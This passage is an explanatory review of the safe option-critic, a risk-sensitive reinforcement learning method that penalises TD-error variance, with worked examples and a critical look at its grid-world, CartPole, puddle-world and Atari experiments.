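# The safe option-critic of Jain, Khetarpal and Precup

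## Options, the option-critic and the paper's meaning of "safe"

The safe option-critic is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Arushi Jain, Khimya Khetarpal and Doina Precup of McGill University presented it in 2018 and published a revised account in 2021. The method learns multi-step behaviours, known as options, and penalises behaviour whose outcomes are hard to predict.

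Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward and ignores how much the reward varies, which the penalty is meant to address. Suppose a delivery robot can take one route that earns 50 points every time or another that earns 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Both average 50, so ordinary reinforcement learning treats them as equal, though the robot's owner may not. In *Safe option-critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) name finance, medicine and industrial automation as areas where the average alone is often not enough. Their penalty makes the agent favour the steady route, and if the designer gives the penalty enough weight, the agent will choose that route even when its average is somewhat lower.

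### Rewards, returns and the TD error

At each time step the agent observes a state (the robot's position, say) and picks an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule for picking actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

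return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 that arrives on the tenth step adds 50 × 0.99⁹ to the return, or about 45.7.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate these values from experience.

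Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this one step at a time. After each step the agent compares what it predicted with the reward it got plus the discounted value of where it ended up. The difference is the TD error, δ. Say the robot values driving down a corridor at 10. It drives, collects a reward of 2 and arrives somewhere it values at 12. With γ = 0.9,

δ = 2 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 2.8.

The step went better than predicted, so the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves from 10 to 10.28.

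Repeated updates shrink the error to zero if the corridor always gives the same result. If the reward there is random, the estimate settles near the correct average, but individual errors still fall above and below zero. The safe option-critic penalizes this remaining variation.

### Options

Choosing every motor command separately is a slow way to plan a trip across a building. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options so that an agent could choose among whole courses of action. An option w has three parts:

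- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an intra-option policy π_w, the rule by which the option picks actions while it runs;
- a termination function β_w, the probability that the option stops in a given state.

Their example is opening a door. The option may start wherever there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination function ends the option once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that lasts exactly one step. They chose the word "option" because they wanted one name for both short and long choices. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup use cooking as their example in the 2018 workshop paper *Safe Option-Critic*, where going to the market, buying vegetables and cooking the dish are options and muscle twitches are the primitive actions.

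A policy over options picks an option, and the agent follows that option's own policy until the option terminates. The policy over options then picks the next one.

Options are usually justified as a way to speed up learning. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that options can help an agent explore, work out which decisions led to a result, and reuse skills on new tasks. They also warn that a set of options that fits the problem badly can slow learning down. Jain and colleagues also argue that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the whole hierarchy will behave safely. Safe parts help, but the transitions between options still need checking, because an option can be steady from start to finish and still leave a robot at the top of a staircase, where the next option has never run.

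### How the option-critic learns options

Sutton and colleagues did not settle how to find good options, and for years the main approach was to find useful subgoals first and then train a policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, dropped the subgoals and learned the intra-option policies and termination functions from the task's ordinary reward, at the same time as the policy over options. The designer has to specify only the number of options. For simplicity, the method lets every option start in any state, and the safe version keeps that assumption.

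The name follows the older "actor-critic" methods, in which an actor picks actions and a critic estimates how good they are. Here the critic needs two connected values. The first is U(s′, w), the value of arriving in state s′ with option w running. On arrival the option either carries on or stops, so U mixes the two cases:

U(s′, w) = (1 − β_w(s′)) · Q(s′, w) + β_w(s′) · V(s′)

Q(s′, w) is the value of the state-option pair, meaning the value of being in s′ and carrying on with w. V(s′) is the value of letting the policy over options choose afresh. The second value, Q_U, belongs to a single action taken while an option runs:

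Q_U(s, w, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, w)

Q_U is the expected reward for the action plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Averaging Q_U over the actions the option's policy might pick gives Q(s, w).

In the robot example, the robot is partway through an option for reaching the lift. Its next action earns a reward of 1 and brings it to a junction, where the option stops with probability 0.25. From the junction, continuing the option is worth 8 and choosing an option afresh is worth 12. The expected value on reaching the junction is therefore U = 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the action is worth Q_U = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

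Learning then follows two gradients, which give the direction in which to nudge each component so that the expected return goes up.

The gradient for the intra-option policy shifts probability from actions with a low Q_U to actions with a high Q_U. It gives more weight to state-option pairs that the agent meets often and early. Q_U includes U, which accounts for what happens after the option stops, so an option gets credit both for the rewards it collects and for where it leaves the agent. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, which train each option to improve its own score regardless of the effect on the rest of the task.

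The termination gradient depends on the advantage of the current option, Q(s′, w) − V(s′). At the junction, the advantage is 8 − 12 = −4. Continuing the option is worse than choosing again, so learning raises the probability of stopping there. A positive advantage would lower that probability.

Both results assume that the goal is to maximise expected return. But Bacon and colleagues say that a designer can put extra information into the objective, as long as it is added as a differentiable term. The safe option-critic does this by adding a weighted score for predictability to the option-critic's expected return.

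The safe option-critic also inherits the option-critic's weaknesses. As Klissarov and colleagues describe, learned options tend to degenerate, so that either each one shrinks to a single step or one option runs the whole time. The termination gradient helps explain why options shrink. If the policy over options always picks the best option, V(s′) equals that option's value, so no option can have a positive advantage and learning can only push stopping probabilities up. A common remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty for switching options.

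Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, go further and argue that the learned termination rule isn't a source of performance. They tested the option-critic in FourRooms, the small grid of connected rooms on which Bacon and colleagues had introduced it. In a version that penalized the agent for every step, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 962.5 steps to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after each step, the expected journey fell almost as much, from 963.2 steps to 122.5. With the original reward, learned termination helped when there were two options and hurt when there were eight.

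On their account, extra options served as backup. Each option chose actions almost deterministically, so it kept choosing the first action that happened to look good. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But the share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Adding some random exploration inside the option during training fixed most of the problem directly. Under the original reward, a single option then reached the goal in 55.4 steps on average instead of 306.7.

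This evidence comes from one floor plan, with two continuous variants that gave noisier results, so it doesn't settle the matter for larger tasks. It is still relevant to the safe option-critic, whose penalty changes the intra-option policies but not termination, and so could work even if learned termination is worthless. But Jain and colleagues ran their own four-room grid with the same near-deterministic softmax temperature of 0.001, so their options may well have locked up in the same way. Liu and Jing did not test the safe version.

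### What counts as safe

The 2021 article defines "safe" narrowly, as behaviour that "avoids regions of state space with high uncertainty in the outcomes of actions". The earlier workshop paper, *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), used a looser notion of preventing undesirable behaviour, and in particular of reducing visits to undesirable states during learning. The article's introduction keeps that aim, but its method pursues it only by treating "undesirable" as "unpredictable".

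Safety in the paper's sense, which is predictability, differs from avoiding harm. If an action wrecks the robot every time, its outcome is perfectly predictable, so the penalty doesn't apply and only a low reward can discourage the action. A gamble counts as unsafe even if all its surprises are pleasant. The phrase "during learning" also involves some tension, because an agent has to visit an erratic region at least a few times before it can find out that the region is erratic.

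The definition also doesn't cover mistakes in the reward itself. In slides also titled *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup quote a much broader description of the safety problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. That description includes harm caused by people specifying the wrong objective. The safe option-critic takes the objective as given and addresses one part of this broader problem.

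"Uncertainty in the outcomes" can mean two things. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, as with a fair die, where a player can know everything about the die and still not know the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the environment, as when a player doesn't know whether the die is loaded. Rolling the die many times removes the ignorance but not the randomness.

Risk-sensitive methods accept the randomness and look for behaviour less exposed to it, while robust methods deal with ignorance, typically by preparing for the worst case among the environments that might be the real one. Jain and colleagues place their work in the risk-sensitive group and aim to trade off the average return against its variance. They make clear in the body of the article that the "model uncertainty" in their abstract means inherent randomness, though the phrase suggests ignorance.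 A robot trained this way should learn to avoid a corridor that was unpredictable during training, but the method doesn't protect it in a corridor that was predictable then and has since iced over.

### Authors, versions and funding

Precup co-wrote the options, option-critic and safe option-critic papers. She wrote the 1999 options paper with Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh while at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At McGill, she wrote the 2017 AAAI paper on the option-critic with Pierre-Luc Bacon and Jean Harb, and then the safe option-critic paper with Jain and Khetarpal. Jain and Khetarpal contributed equally, according to a footnote in the journal version.

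The first version was a paper for the 2018 Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop. Cambridge University Press published the revised version, *Safe option-critic*, online in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* on 7 April 2021. The revised version keeps the core idea and the same three Atari games, but it uses different settings for the grid world and replaces a pole-balancing task with a "puddle world", in which the agent crosses a square with an erratic patch in the middle.

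Both versions also acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving (University of Waterloo, 2025), but neither identifies the grant. The money probably came from a grant of $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research in Montreal, of which $800,000 went to Precup and her McGill colleague Joelle Pineau (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

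## How the penalty on unpredictable outcomes works

Precup had worked on a penalty for unpredictable outcomes five years before the safe option-critic, in a method without options. Exploration methods often give an agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar states and actions. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, argued against this bonus where safety matters. They wanted the agent to prefer states where the effects of its actions are easy to predict, which they called controllable states.

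### Controllability before options

They computed controllability from the TD error:

C(s, a) = −E[|δ|]

Here E stands for the average over many occasions on which the agent takes action a in state s. A perfectly predictable action scores zero, and everything else scores below zero. The agent keeps a running estimate of C alongside its estimate of Q, which costs almost nothing because it has to compute δ anyway. It then picks the action with the highest

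Q(s, a) + weight × C(s, a).

With a penalty weight of 0.5, an action worth 10 with an average error of 6 scores 7, so it ranks below an action worth 8 with no error.

Gehring and Precup used absolute errors because a few extreme values can dominate an average of squares. If nine TD errors have size 1 and a tenth has size 20, the tenth makes up 69% of the sum of absolute errors but 98% of the sum of squares. TD errors are especially noisy because they come from value estimates that keep changing as the agent learns.

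The first test was an 18-by-18 grid with slippery patches. An ordinary step gave a reward of −1, while a step out of a slippery square gave a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. The agent learned faster with the controllability term than without it, and its returns varied less. Intermediate weights on the term gave the most stable results.

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup also tested a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random wind. Staying up takes many good actions, and a single bad one can cause a crash. Over 50 runs, agents with the controllability term flew significantly better than those without it. Giving the term a weight of 50 greatly improved early learning, but those agents became too cautious, explored too little and ended up with a suboptimal way of flying.

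Gehring and Precup suggested lowering the weight over time to fix this. Jain and colleagues later suggested the opposite for their own penalty, starting with a low weight so that the agent explores, then raising it. The better schedule probably depends on how much harm early mistakes do, since a crash during training does real damage to a physical helicopter but not to a simulated one.

### The new objective

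The safe option-critic scores a state-option pair instead of a single action, and squares the error:

C(s, w) = −E[δ²]

The average now also covers the actions that option w might take in state s. In the 2021 article, Jain and colleagues start from the variance of the TD error, which is E[δ²] − (E[δ])². When the value estimates are right, the average TD error is zero, so the variance equals E[δ²].

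Squaring removes the protection against outliers and makes the penalty sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the return but quadruples the penalty, so a value of ψ that works in one task may not suit another.

The larger change is where the score goes. Gehring and Precup used it only to choose actions, so a designer could later set the weight to zero and act on the value estimates alone. Jain and colleagues put it into the training objective, where it shapes the options' policies themselves:

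J = E[Q(s₀, w₀) + ψ · C(s₀, w₀)]

Here s₀ is the state where an episode starts and w₀ is the first option. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup also considered a hard limit on C, but someone would have had to choose it for each environment. With a penalty, the agent will still accept any amount of unpredictability if the expected return is high enough.

### The gradient

To train the options, the agent needs to know how J changes with θ, the parameters of the intra-option policies. The Q part gives the option-critic's usual gradient. The C part, written out over the possible first actions, is

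C(s₀, w₀) = −Σ π_w₀(a | s₀) · δ(s₀, w₀, a)².

A change in θ could affect this through the probabilities of the actions or through the TD errors, and the product rule gives a term for each:

∂C/∂θ = −Σ (∂π_w₀/∂θ) · δ² − 2 Σ π_w₀ · δ · (∂δ/∂θ)

The last term turns out to be zero. The 2021 article defines the TD error as

δ = R + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, w) − Q_U(s, w, a),

where R is the reward received. Q_U is the expected reward plus exactly the same discounted sum. If a change in the policy raises the value of what follows by 3, the sum and the prediction both rise by 3γ and δ stays the same. So ∂δ/∂θ = 0, and the intra-option policy receives one extra term:

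−ψ Σ (∂π_w₀(a | s₀)/∂θ) · δ(s₀, w₀, a)²

At the start of an episode, the penalty amounts to valuing each action at Q_U − ψδ² instead of Q_U. Only differences between actions matter, because their probabilities must add up to one, so the penalty cancels out if every possible first action is equally noisy.

The termination functions have their own parameters, ν, which don't affect which action an option picks in s₀. They affect δ only through U, where the same cancellation happens. C therefore doesn't depend on ν, and the termination gradient is the same as in the option-critic. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that each option's policy handles safety, so termination only has to be based on expected return.

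### The algorithm

For a small environment where the agent can keep its values in a table, the 2021 procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent starts in s₀, and the policy over options picks w₀.
2. The current option picks an action, and the agent observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. The agent computes δ = r + γ[(1 − β_w(s′)) · Q(s′, w) + β_w(s′) · max Q(s′, w′)] − Q_U(s, w, a), where the maximum is over all options w′. If the episode has ended, δ = r − Q_U(s, w, a).
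4. On the first step, the agent stores its action a₀ and the value of δ². If it later returns to s₀ with w₀ running, it replaces both with the new ones.
5. It moves Q_U by a fraction of δ.
6. It updates the intra-option policies. The ordinary part makes the current action more likely if that action is better than the option's average, and less likely if it is worse. The penalty part makes a₀ less likely in s₀, in proportion to ψ times the stored δ².
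7. It updates the termination function, picks a new option if the current one stops, and goes back to step 2 unless the episode has ended.

The penalty part of step 6 runs at every step of the episode, although the gradient includes it only once. The agent therefore makes 10 corrections in a 10-step episode and 300 in a 300-step episode, usually from a single measurement. This roughly multiplies ψ by the length of the episode, so the effective penalty is larger than the published values of ψ. The multiplier is largest early in training, when the agent wanders, and falls as the agent finds shorter routes.

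### A worked example

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 50 points in 10 steps or in 20. The short route begins with a frozen square, where the reward is random but averages zero, and the long route avoids it. With γ = 0.99 and no other randomness, the expected return is about 45.7 (50 × 0.99⁹) for the short route and about 41.3 (50 × 0.99¹⁹) for the long one, so the ordinary option-critic should prefer the short route.

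The 2018 and 2021 versions of the paper used different values of ψ and different rewards for frozen squares. In 2018, Jain and colleagues drew the rewards uniformly from −15 to 15, giving a variance of 75. In 2021, they drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, giving a variance of 225.

| | Variance of frozen reward | ψ | Penalty | Short route after penalty | Long route |
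|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 settings | 75 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| 2021 settings | 225 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 41.3 |

With the 2018 settings, the robot should still cross the frozen square, but only just, since a ψ of about 0.058 would make the two routes equally good. With the 2021 settings, the penalty is six times as large, so the robot should clearly take the detour.

These figures follow the objective. The algorithm's repeated corrections could easily tip the close 2018 case the other way.

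### The formula and the algorithm measure different things

The table applies the 2021 formula to both sets of numbers, because the 2018 formula would give no penalty at all. In 2018, Jain and colleagues wrote δ with the expected reward r(s, a) in place of the reward received:

δ = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, w) − Q_U(s, w, a)

The first two terms together define Q_U, so with exact values δ is always zero, however erratic the environment is. The 2021 version partly fixes this by using the actual reward, which leaves δ = R − r(s, a), the random part of the reward.

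The 2021 formula still averages over the possible next states, so it leaves out randomness in where the agent ends up. Suppose a robot steps onto ice and is equally likely to slide to a square worth 40 or a square worth 0, with no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and the formula gives δ = 0. The algorithm uses the square where the robot lands, so δ is either 19.8 or −19.8, and the squared error is about 392 either way. Jain and colleagues say that the variance of the TD error comes from both rewards and transitions, which is true of their algorithm but not of their formula.

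This also undermines the result about termination. If δ depends on where the robot actually lands, the terms no longer cancel. An option that stopped on the bad square and let a better option take over would raise the value of that square and narrow the gap between the two outcomes. Stopping would then affect controllability, and a full gradient would include that effect. The term that vanished from the intra-option gradient would also remain.

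The algorithm's δ also contains learning error. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, split the expected squared TD error into an aleatoric part, which is the noise in the environment, and an epistemic part, which is the squared distance between the agent's estimate and the true average.

The epistemic part can be large even on a perfectly safe route. Suppose the agent has learned that the next square is worth 40 but still values the step leading there at 10. If the step earns no reward, δ = 0.99 × 40 − 10 = 29.6. The squared error is about 876, nearly four times the variance of the 2021 frozen reward. The agent would therefore penalise the step while learning that it is a good one.

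Gehring and Precup knew that their measure mixed noise with poorly learned values, and they considered this useful. Mixing the two leads the agent to stay in stable or familiar states at first, which can help it survive long enough to learn about the others. Gehring and Precup also averaged the errors over many visits, while the safe option-critic uses only the latest squared error.

### Seeking out the same errors

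Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, training a second value function to guide exploration toward large TD errors. They noted that Gehring and Precup had used the same error as a "negative signal".

Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) developed this idea further in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*. They train one policy to earn reward and another to find the first policy's largest TD errors, because a large error probably marks something the agent hasn't learned yet. During training, the agent chooses between the actions the two policies propose.

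They tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, each with three kinds of reward. The method helped most when every action had a cost and the only positive reward was at the goal. On a pendulum task with this kind of reward, Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm they started from, never reached the goal on its own.

When an agent gets a large TD error on a square it has visited only twice, the safe option-critic discourages it from returning, while Griesbach and D'Eramo's method encourages it to return. Either could be wrong, because the error alone doesn't show whether the square is erratic or just unfamiliar. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards produce errors that never go away, and that their exploration policy might get stuck on them. The safe option-critic might instead abandon a good route before learning that it is reliable.

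Carrasco-Davis and colleagues train several value estimators at once to separate noise from the agent's lack of knowledge. The estimators' disagreement indicates how much the agent still has to learn, while the spread of returns they predict on average indicates the noise. A penalty on the noise alone would fit Jain and colleagues' stated aim better.

### Only the first step counts

The objective includes the controllability of only the initial state-option pair. If the frozen square in the example were the second step of the short route, a robot with exact values would get no penalty for crossing it, and the short route would score higher under both settings. Gehring and Precup's rule didn't have this gap because it applied at every choice of action. For one of their tasks, they also extended it to include the controllability of later states.

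Jain and colleagues argue that the first squared error does reflect what happens later, because noisy rewards along the way keep changing the value estimates. This is partly true. In their 2021 grid world, the safe agent moved its estimates by half of each TD error. At that rate, the estimate for a step whose reward has a variance of 225 never settles and keeps a variance of about 75. Some of that variance feeds back into the TD error of the step before. But the amount depends heavily on the learning rate, and it would shrink towards zero if the learning rate did, as it must for the estimates to become exact.

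Random starting positions are probably more important. In the grid world, an episode could start anywhere except the goal, so some episodes started next to the frozen patch. An option that had learned to turn away there would also turn away when the agent arrived from elsewhere. A task that always starts from the same place lacks this protection, unless the agent uses a neural network, where a change to the policy in one state also affects the policy in similar states.

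Jain and colleagues list the restriction as a limitation of their method. They suggest extending the penalty to every state-option pair along the trajectory, which they think could further reduce risk and speed up learning.

### Do safe options make a safe agent?

The penalty also doesn't apply to the policy over options, which selects options by expected return alone. At a junction where one option is worth 45 with highly variable rewards and another is worth a steady 44, it selects the first. Jain and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2018 that training each option with the penalty leads to risk-averse behaviour overall, consistent with their broader argument that making the individual options safe makes the whole agent safe.

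The argument holds for a strict prohibition. If no option ever steps onto a frozen square from any state in which it might run, then no sequence of options will either, whatever the policy over options chooses. But the safe option-critic doesn't guarantee this, because a high enough reward can outweigh its penalty, and the penalty applies to an option only in states where that option has begun an episode.

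The argument is weaker for variance because small amounts of variance add up, even if every option is fairly steady. Twenty steps whose rewards each vary independently with a variance of 10 give a return with a variance of about 166 when γ = 0.99. That is more than twice the variance of a frozen square in the 2018 version. A limit on each step would also have to account for how many steps the agent might take.

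Each option that Jain and colleagues trained for the 2021 article learned to behave safely in only part of the grid, and they found the combined policy more sensible than the individual options. The agent's safety therefore depended partly on which option ran where, a choice that the penalty doesn't influence directly. In 2018 they had suggested a possible remedy, to train options with different degrees of controllability and let the policy over options choose among them according to how much caution each part of the environment needs.

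## What the experiments measured and found

Jain and colleagues tested the penalty on three small control tasks and three Atari games, comparing each penalised agent with an otherwise similar one that had ψ = 0. In the small tasks, the penalised agents' returns varied less. The Atari results depend heavily on the choice of ψ, and the comparison with agents that don't use options isn't fair.

### Four rooms

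The first task is the grid of four connected rooms, where the agent must walk to a fixed goal worth 50 points. Ordinary squares and walls give a reward of zero. One hallway on the way to the goal has a patch of frozen squares, whose random rewards also average zero. The agent learns four options, starts each episode on a random square and has 500 steps to reach the goal. The environment picks the direction at random on a fifth of the agent's moves.

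In 2018, Jain and colleagues ran 200 trials of 600 episodes, training an agent from scratch in each. In 2021 they ran 50 trials of 500 episodes, with the noisier ice described earlier. Crossing two squares of this ice adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 21 to a return that would otherwise be below 50.

The sample routes look the same in both versions. The ordinary agent takes the shortest way to the goal, crossing the ice if necessary, and the safe agent goes around the ice. Over 80 test trials, the ordinary agents used the two hallways about equally, while the safe agents favoured the one without ice. The safe agents' returns also had a smaller standard deviation across trials. In 2021, Jain and colleagues found the same for the sum of absolute TD errors in an episode.

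One plot in the 2021 article compares values of ψ with every other setting fixed. A ψ of 0.1 gave the highest average return and a much smaller spread. The agent with ψ = 0 presumably hadn't found the best routes within 500 episodes, because a cautious agent shouldn't be able to get a higher average return than one that had. Noisy rewards make values harder to learn, so staying off the ice may have helped the safe agent learn faster, as it did for Gehring and Precup's agent.

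### CartPole and the puddle world

CartPole appears only in the 2018 version. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it, and earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. Jain and colleagues again used four options and averaged the results over 50 trials. They replaced the table of values with a linear approximation, which divides the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed into coarse bins. With the best setting, ψ = 0.25, the agent learned faster and its returns varied less than with ψ = 0. Jain and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped the agent identify situations where the pole might topple.

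This result is hard to explain as avoidance of randomness. CartPole's rewards and physics aren't random, apart from small differences in the starting position. The TD errors must come mainly from the agent's own learning and from the coarse bins, which treat different situations as the same. If the penalty helped, it probably steered the agent away from situations it predicted badly. That may be useful, but it's different from avoiding the inherent uncertainty that the 2021 article sets out to address.

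The 2021 article uses a puddle world instead. The agent moves around a square with sides of length 1, in steps of 0.05 along one axis at a time, with a little random drift. Reaching the goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 50. In the middle is a square puddle with sides of length 0.4, where rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8. The agent has two options, and an episode can last up to 5,000 steps.

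Returns varied less across 50 trials for the safe agent (ψ = 0.015) than for the ordinary agent (ψ = 0). The safe agent's sample routes went around the puddle, while the ordinary agent's went through it. A map of visits during one episode, averaged over the trials, also showed the safe agent visiting the puddle less often.

The puddle world is an easy test, though, because the agent can avoid the puddle with almost no loss of return. It can't move diagonally, so going along the bottom edge and then up the right side takes as many steps as zigzagging through the middle. Ignoring the drift, every starting point outside the puddle has a dry route as short as any wet one. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can lead the agent to choose the steadier of two equally short routes, but it gives little evidence of how much average return the agent would give up for a steadier one.

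### Problems with the small-task comparisons

In the four rooms and the puddle world, Jain and colleagues tuned the ordinary and safe agents separately. The two agents in the main comparisons therefore differ in their step sizes as well as in ψ. Where a cell has two numbers, the first belongs to the ordinary agent and the second to the safe one:

| | Four rooms, 2018 | Four rooms, 2021 | CartPole, 2018 | Puddle world, 2021 |
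|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.015 |
| Step size for values | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Step size for intra-option policies | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Step size for termination | 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.05 |

In the puddle world, the safe agent's step sizes were five times as large as the other agent's throughout. Tuning each agent separately is a reasonable way to compare them at their best, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Larger steps carry the value of the goal back to distant squares sooner, so fewer agents may still be wandering late in training, and that alone could narrow the spread of returns. The 2021 plot for the four rooms largely avoids this problem by varying only ψ, but there is no equivalent plot for the puddle world.

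The spread itself isn't quite what the method is supposed to reduce. Each point on a learning curve combines one episode from each of 50 or 200 separately trained agents. The variance of those returns has two parts:

total variance = average variance of each agent's own return + variance between the agents' average returns

A narrower band on the curve could mean that each agent behaves more predictably, which is the aim, or that training produces more similar agents. For example, if half the agents always earn 45 and the other half always earn 25, the standard deviation on the curve is 10 even though every agent is perfectly predictable. Jain and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by freezing each trained policy and running it for many episodes.

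Jain and colleagues wanted to reduce visits to undesirable states during learning, but they counted visits to the frozen squares during testing, after learning had finished. An agent could cross the ice hundreds of times while learning to avoid it, and the map of test visits would not show those crossings. The narrower bands on the learning curves are indirect evidence of fewer crossings during training, but counting them as they happened would have given direct evidence.

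### Atari: A2OC and Safe-A2OC

The Atari experiments test whether the penalty works with a neural network that learns from screen images. They build on the asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C runs many copies of a game in parallel, and all of them update one shared network. The copies are usually in different parts of the game, which makes the training data more varied and the learning more stable.

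Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, added options to this design to create the asynchronous advantage option-critic, or A2OC. They also added the deliberation cost for switching options, so the agent becomes more likely to stop an option only if the option is worse than choosing afresh by more than that cost. Safe-A2OC adds the controllability penalty to A2OC's update of the intra-option policies.

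Jain and colleagues trained agents with four options, 16 parallel copies and a deliberation cost of 0.02 on Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Q\*bert. They trained for 80 million frames, then averaged the scores over 100 test games. The table gives the average score for each ψ, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A2OC) | 2285.4 (756.64) | 760.71 (204.08) | 16881.25 (6107.04) |
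| 0.05 | 2481.2 (909.48) | 569 (158.77) | 17642.0 (3346.85) |
| 0.10 | 2710.9 (598.69) | 925.43 (211.52) | 14490.0 (5962) |
| 0.15 | 2055.8 (468.09) | 781.31 (168.79) | 1477.5 (961.85) |
| 0.25 | 2290.4 (855.00) | 458.82 (107.77) | 298.25 (133.71) |

With the best ψ for each game, the safe agent's average score was higher than the ordinary agent's by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q\*bert. The standard deviation of its scores was 21% lower in Ms. Pac-Man and 45% lower in Q\*bert, but 4% higher in Amidar. The Q\*bert figure means that the variance was about 70% lower, although Jain and colleagues write that the safe agent had almost half the variance of the ordinary one.

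Scores did not change steadily with ψ. In Amidar, a ψ of 0.05 cut the score by a quarter, but a ψ of 0.1 gave the best score. A penalty that grows smoothly with ψ is unlikely to cause this by itself. Luck in training is a more plausible explanation, though the settings also differed slightly. Jain and colleagues list the share of option choices made at random as "0.2/0.3" for ψ = 0.05 and 0.2 for every other ψ.

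The pattern is clearer in Q\*bert at higher values of ψ, where the score fell to 1477.5 at ψ = 0.15 and 298.25 at ψ = 0.25. The latter is not far above the 163.9 that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists for random play. The agent with the worst average also had by far the smallest standard deviation, because nearly all its scores were bad. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor results at high ψ to agents that became too risk-averse and explored too little.

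If each average comes from 100 independent games, its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. On this rough estimate, the 761-point gain in Q\*bert has a standard error of about 696, so chance in the test games could easily produce it. The gains in Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar are more than four times their standard errors. But these standard errors cover only luck during testing, and the swings in Amidar suggest that luck during training matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues also picked the best of four penalised agents for each game, which would tend to produce an apparent gain even if the penalty did nothing.

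Results from several training runs could settle this, but the two versions of the paper describe their averages in ways that are hard to reconcile. Both print identical averages and standard deviations. The 2021 article describes them as averages over five independent training runs with different random starting conditions (seeds), while the 2018 paper mentions only 100 games. Neither version reports how much the average score varied between training runs.

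### Training curves and styles of play

In 2018, Jain and colleagues reported that the right ψ improved the training curves in all three games. The 2021 curves, which average five runs per game, still show an improvement in Amidar with ψ = 0.15, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that training performance rose only marginally in Ms. Pac-Man and matched the baseline in Q\*bert. They conclude that penalising the variance of the TD error "might not always result in a performance boost". The evidence for higher scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert therefore comes almost entirely from the test results.

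Jain and colleagues also looked at how the trained agents played Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Eating a large power pellet makes the ghosts flee for a while and lets the player earn bonus points. In a sample game, the Safe-A2OC agent ate all four power pellets before losing its first life, while the A2OC agent ate only one. They take this to mean that the penalty helped the agent learn where the variability in its rewards came from.

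One sample game from each agent can't support that conclusion. Power pellets make the ghosts harmless but also create a chance of large bonuses, so a penalty on variable rewards could just as well lead an agent to avoid the pellets. The penalty applies only to the first action of a game, before any ghost is close, so it could affect how the agent handles ghosts only through the shared network. A simpler explanation is that this agent had learned to play better, for whatever reason.

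The evidence from Amidar is similar. In this game, the player paints rectangles by walking along their sides, and completing certain parts of the board briefly disarms the enemies. In the final frames of three randomly chosen games, the safe agent had painted more rectangles. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work study the agents' behaviour more formally, including with human judges.

### The comparison with single-action agents

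Jain and colleagues also report that Safe-A2OC beat agents without options in two of the three games. They took the scores of those agents from earlier papers:

| Game | A3C | DQN | Double DQN | Duelling | Safe-A2OC, best ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 850.7 | 763.5 | 1241.3 | 2250.6 | 2710.9 |
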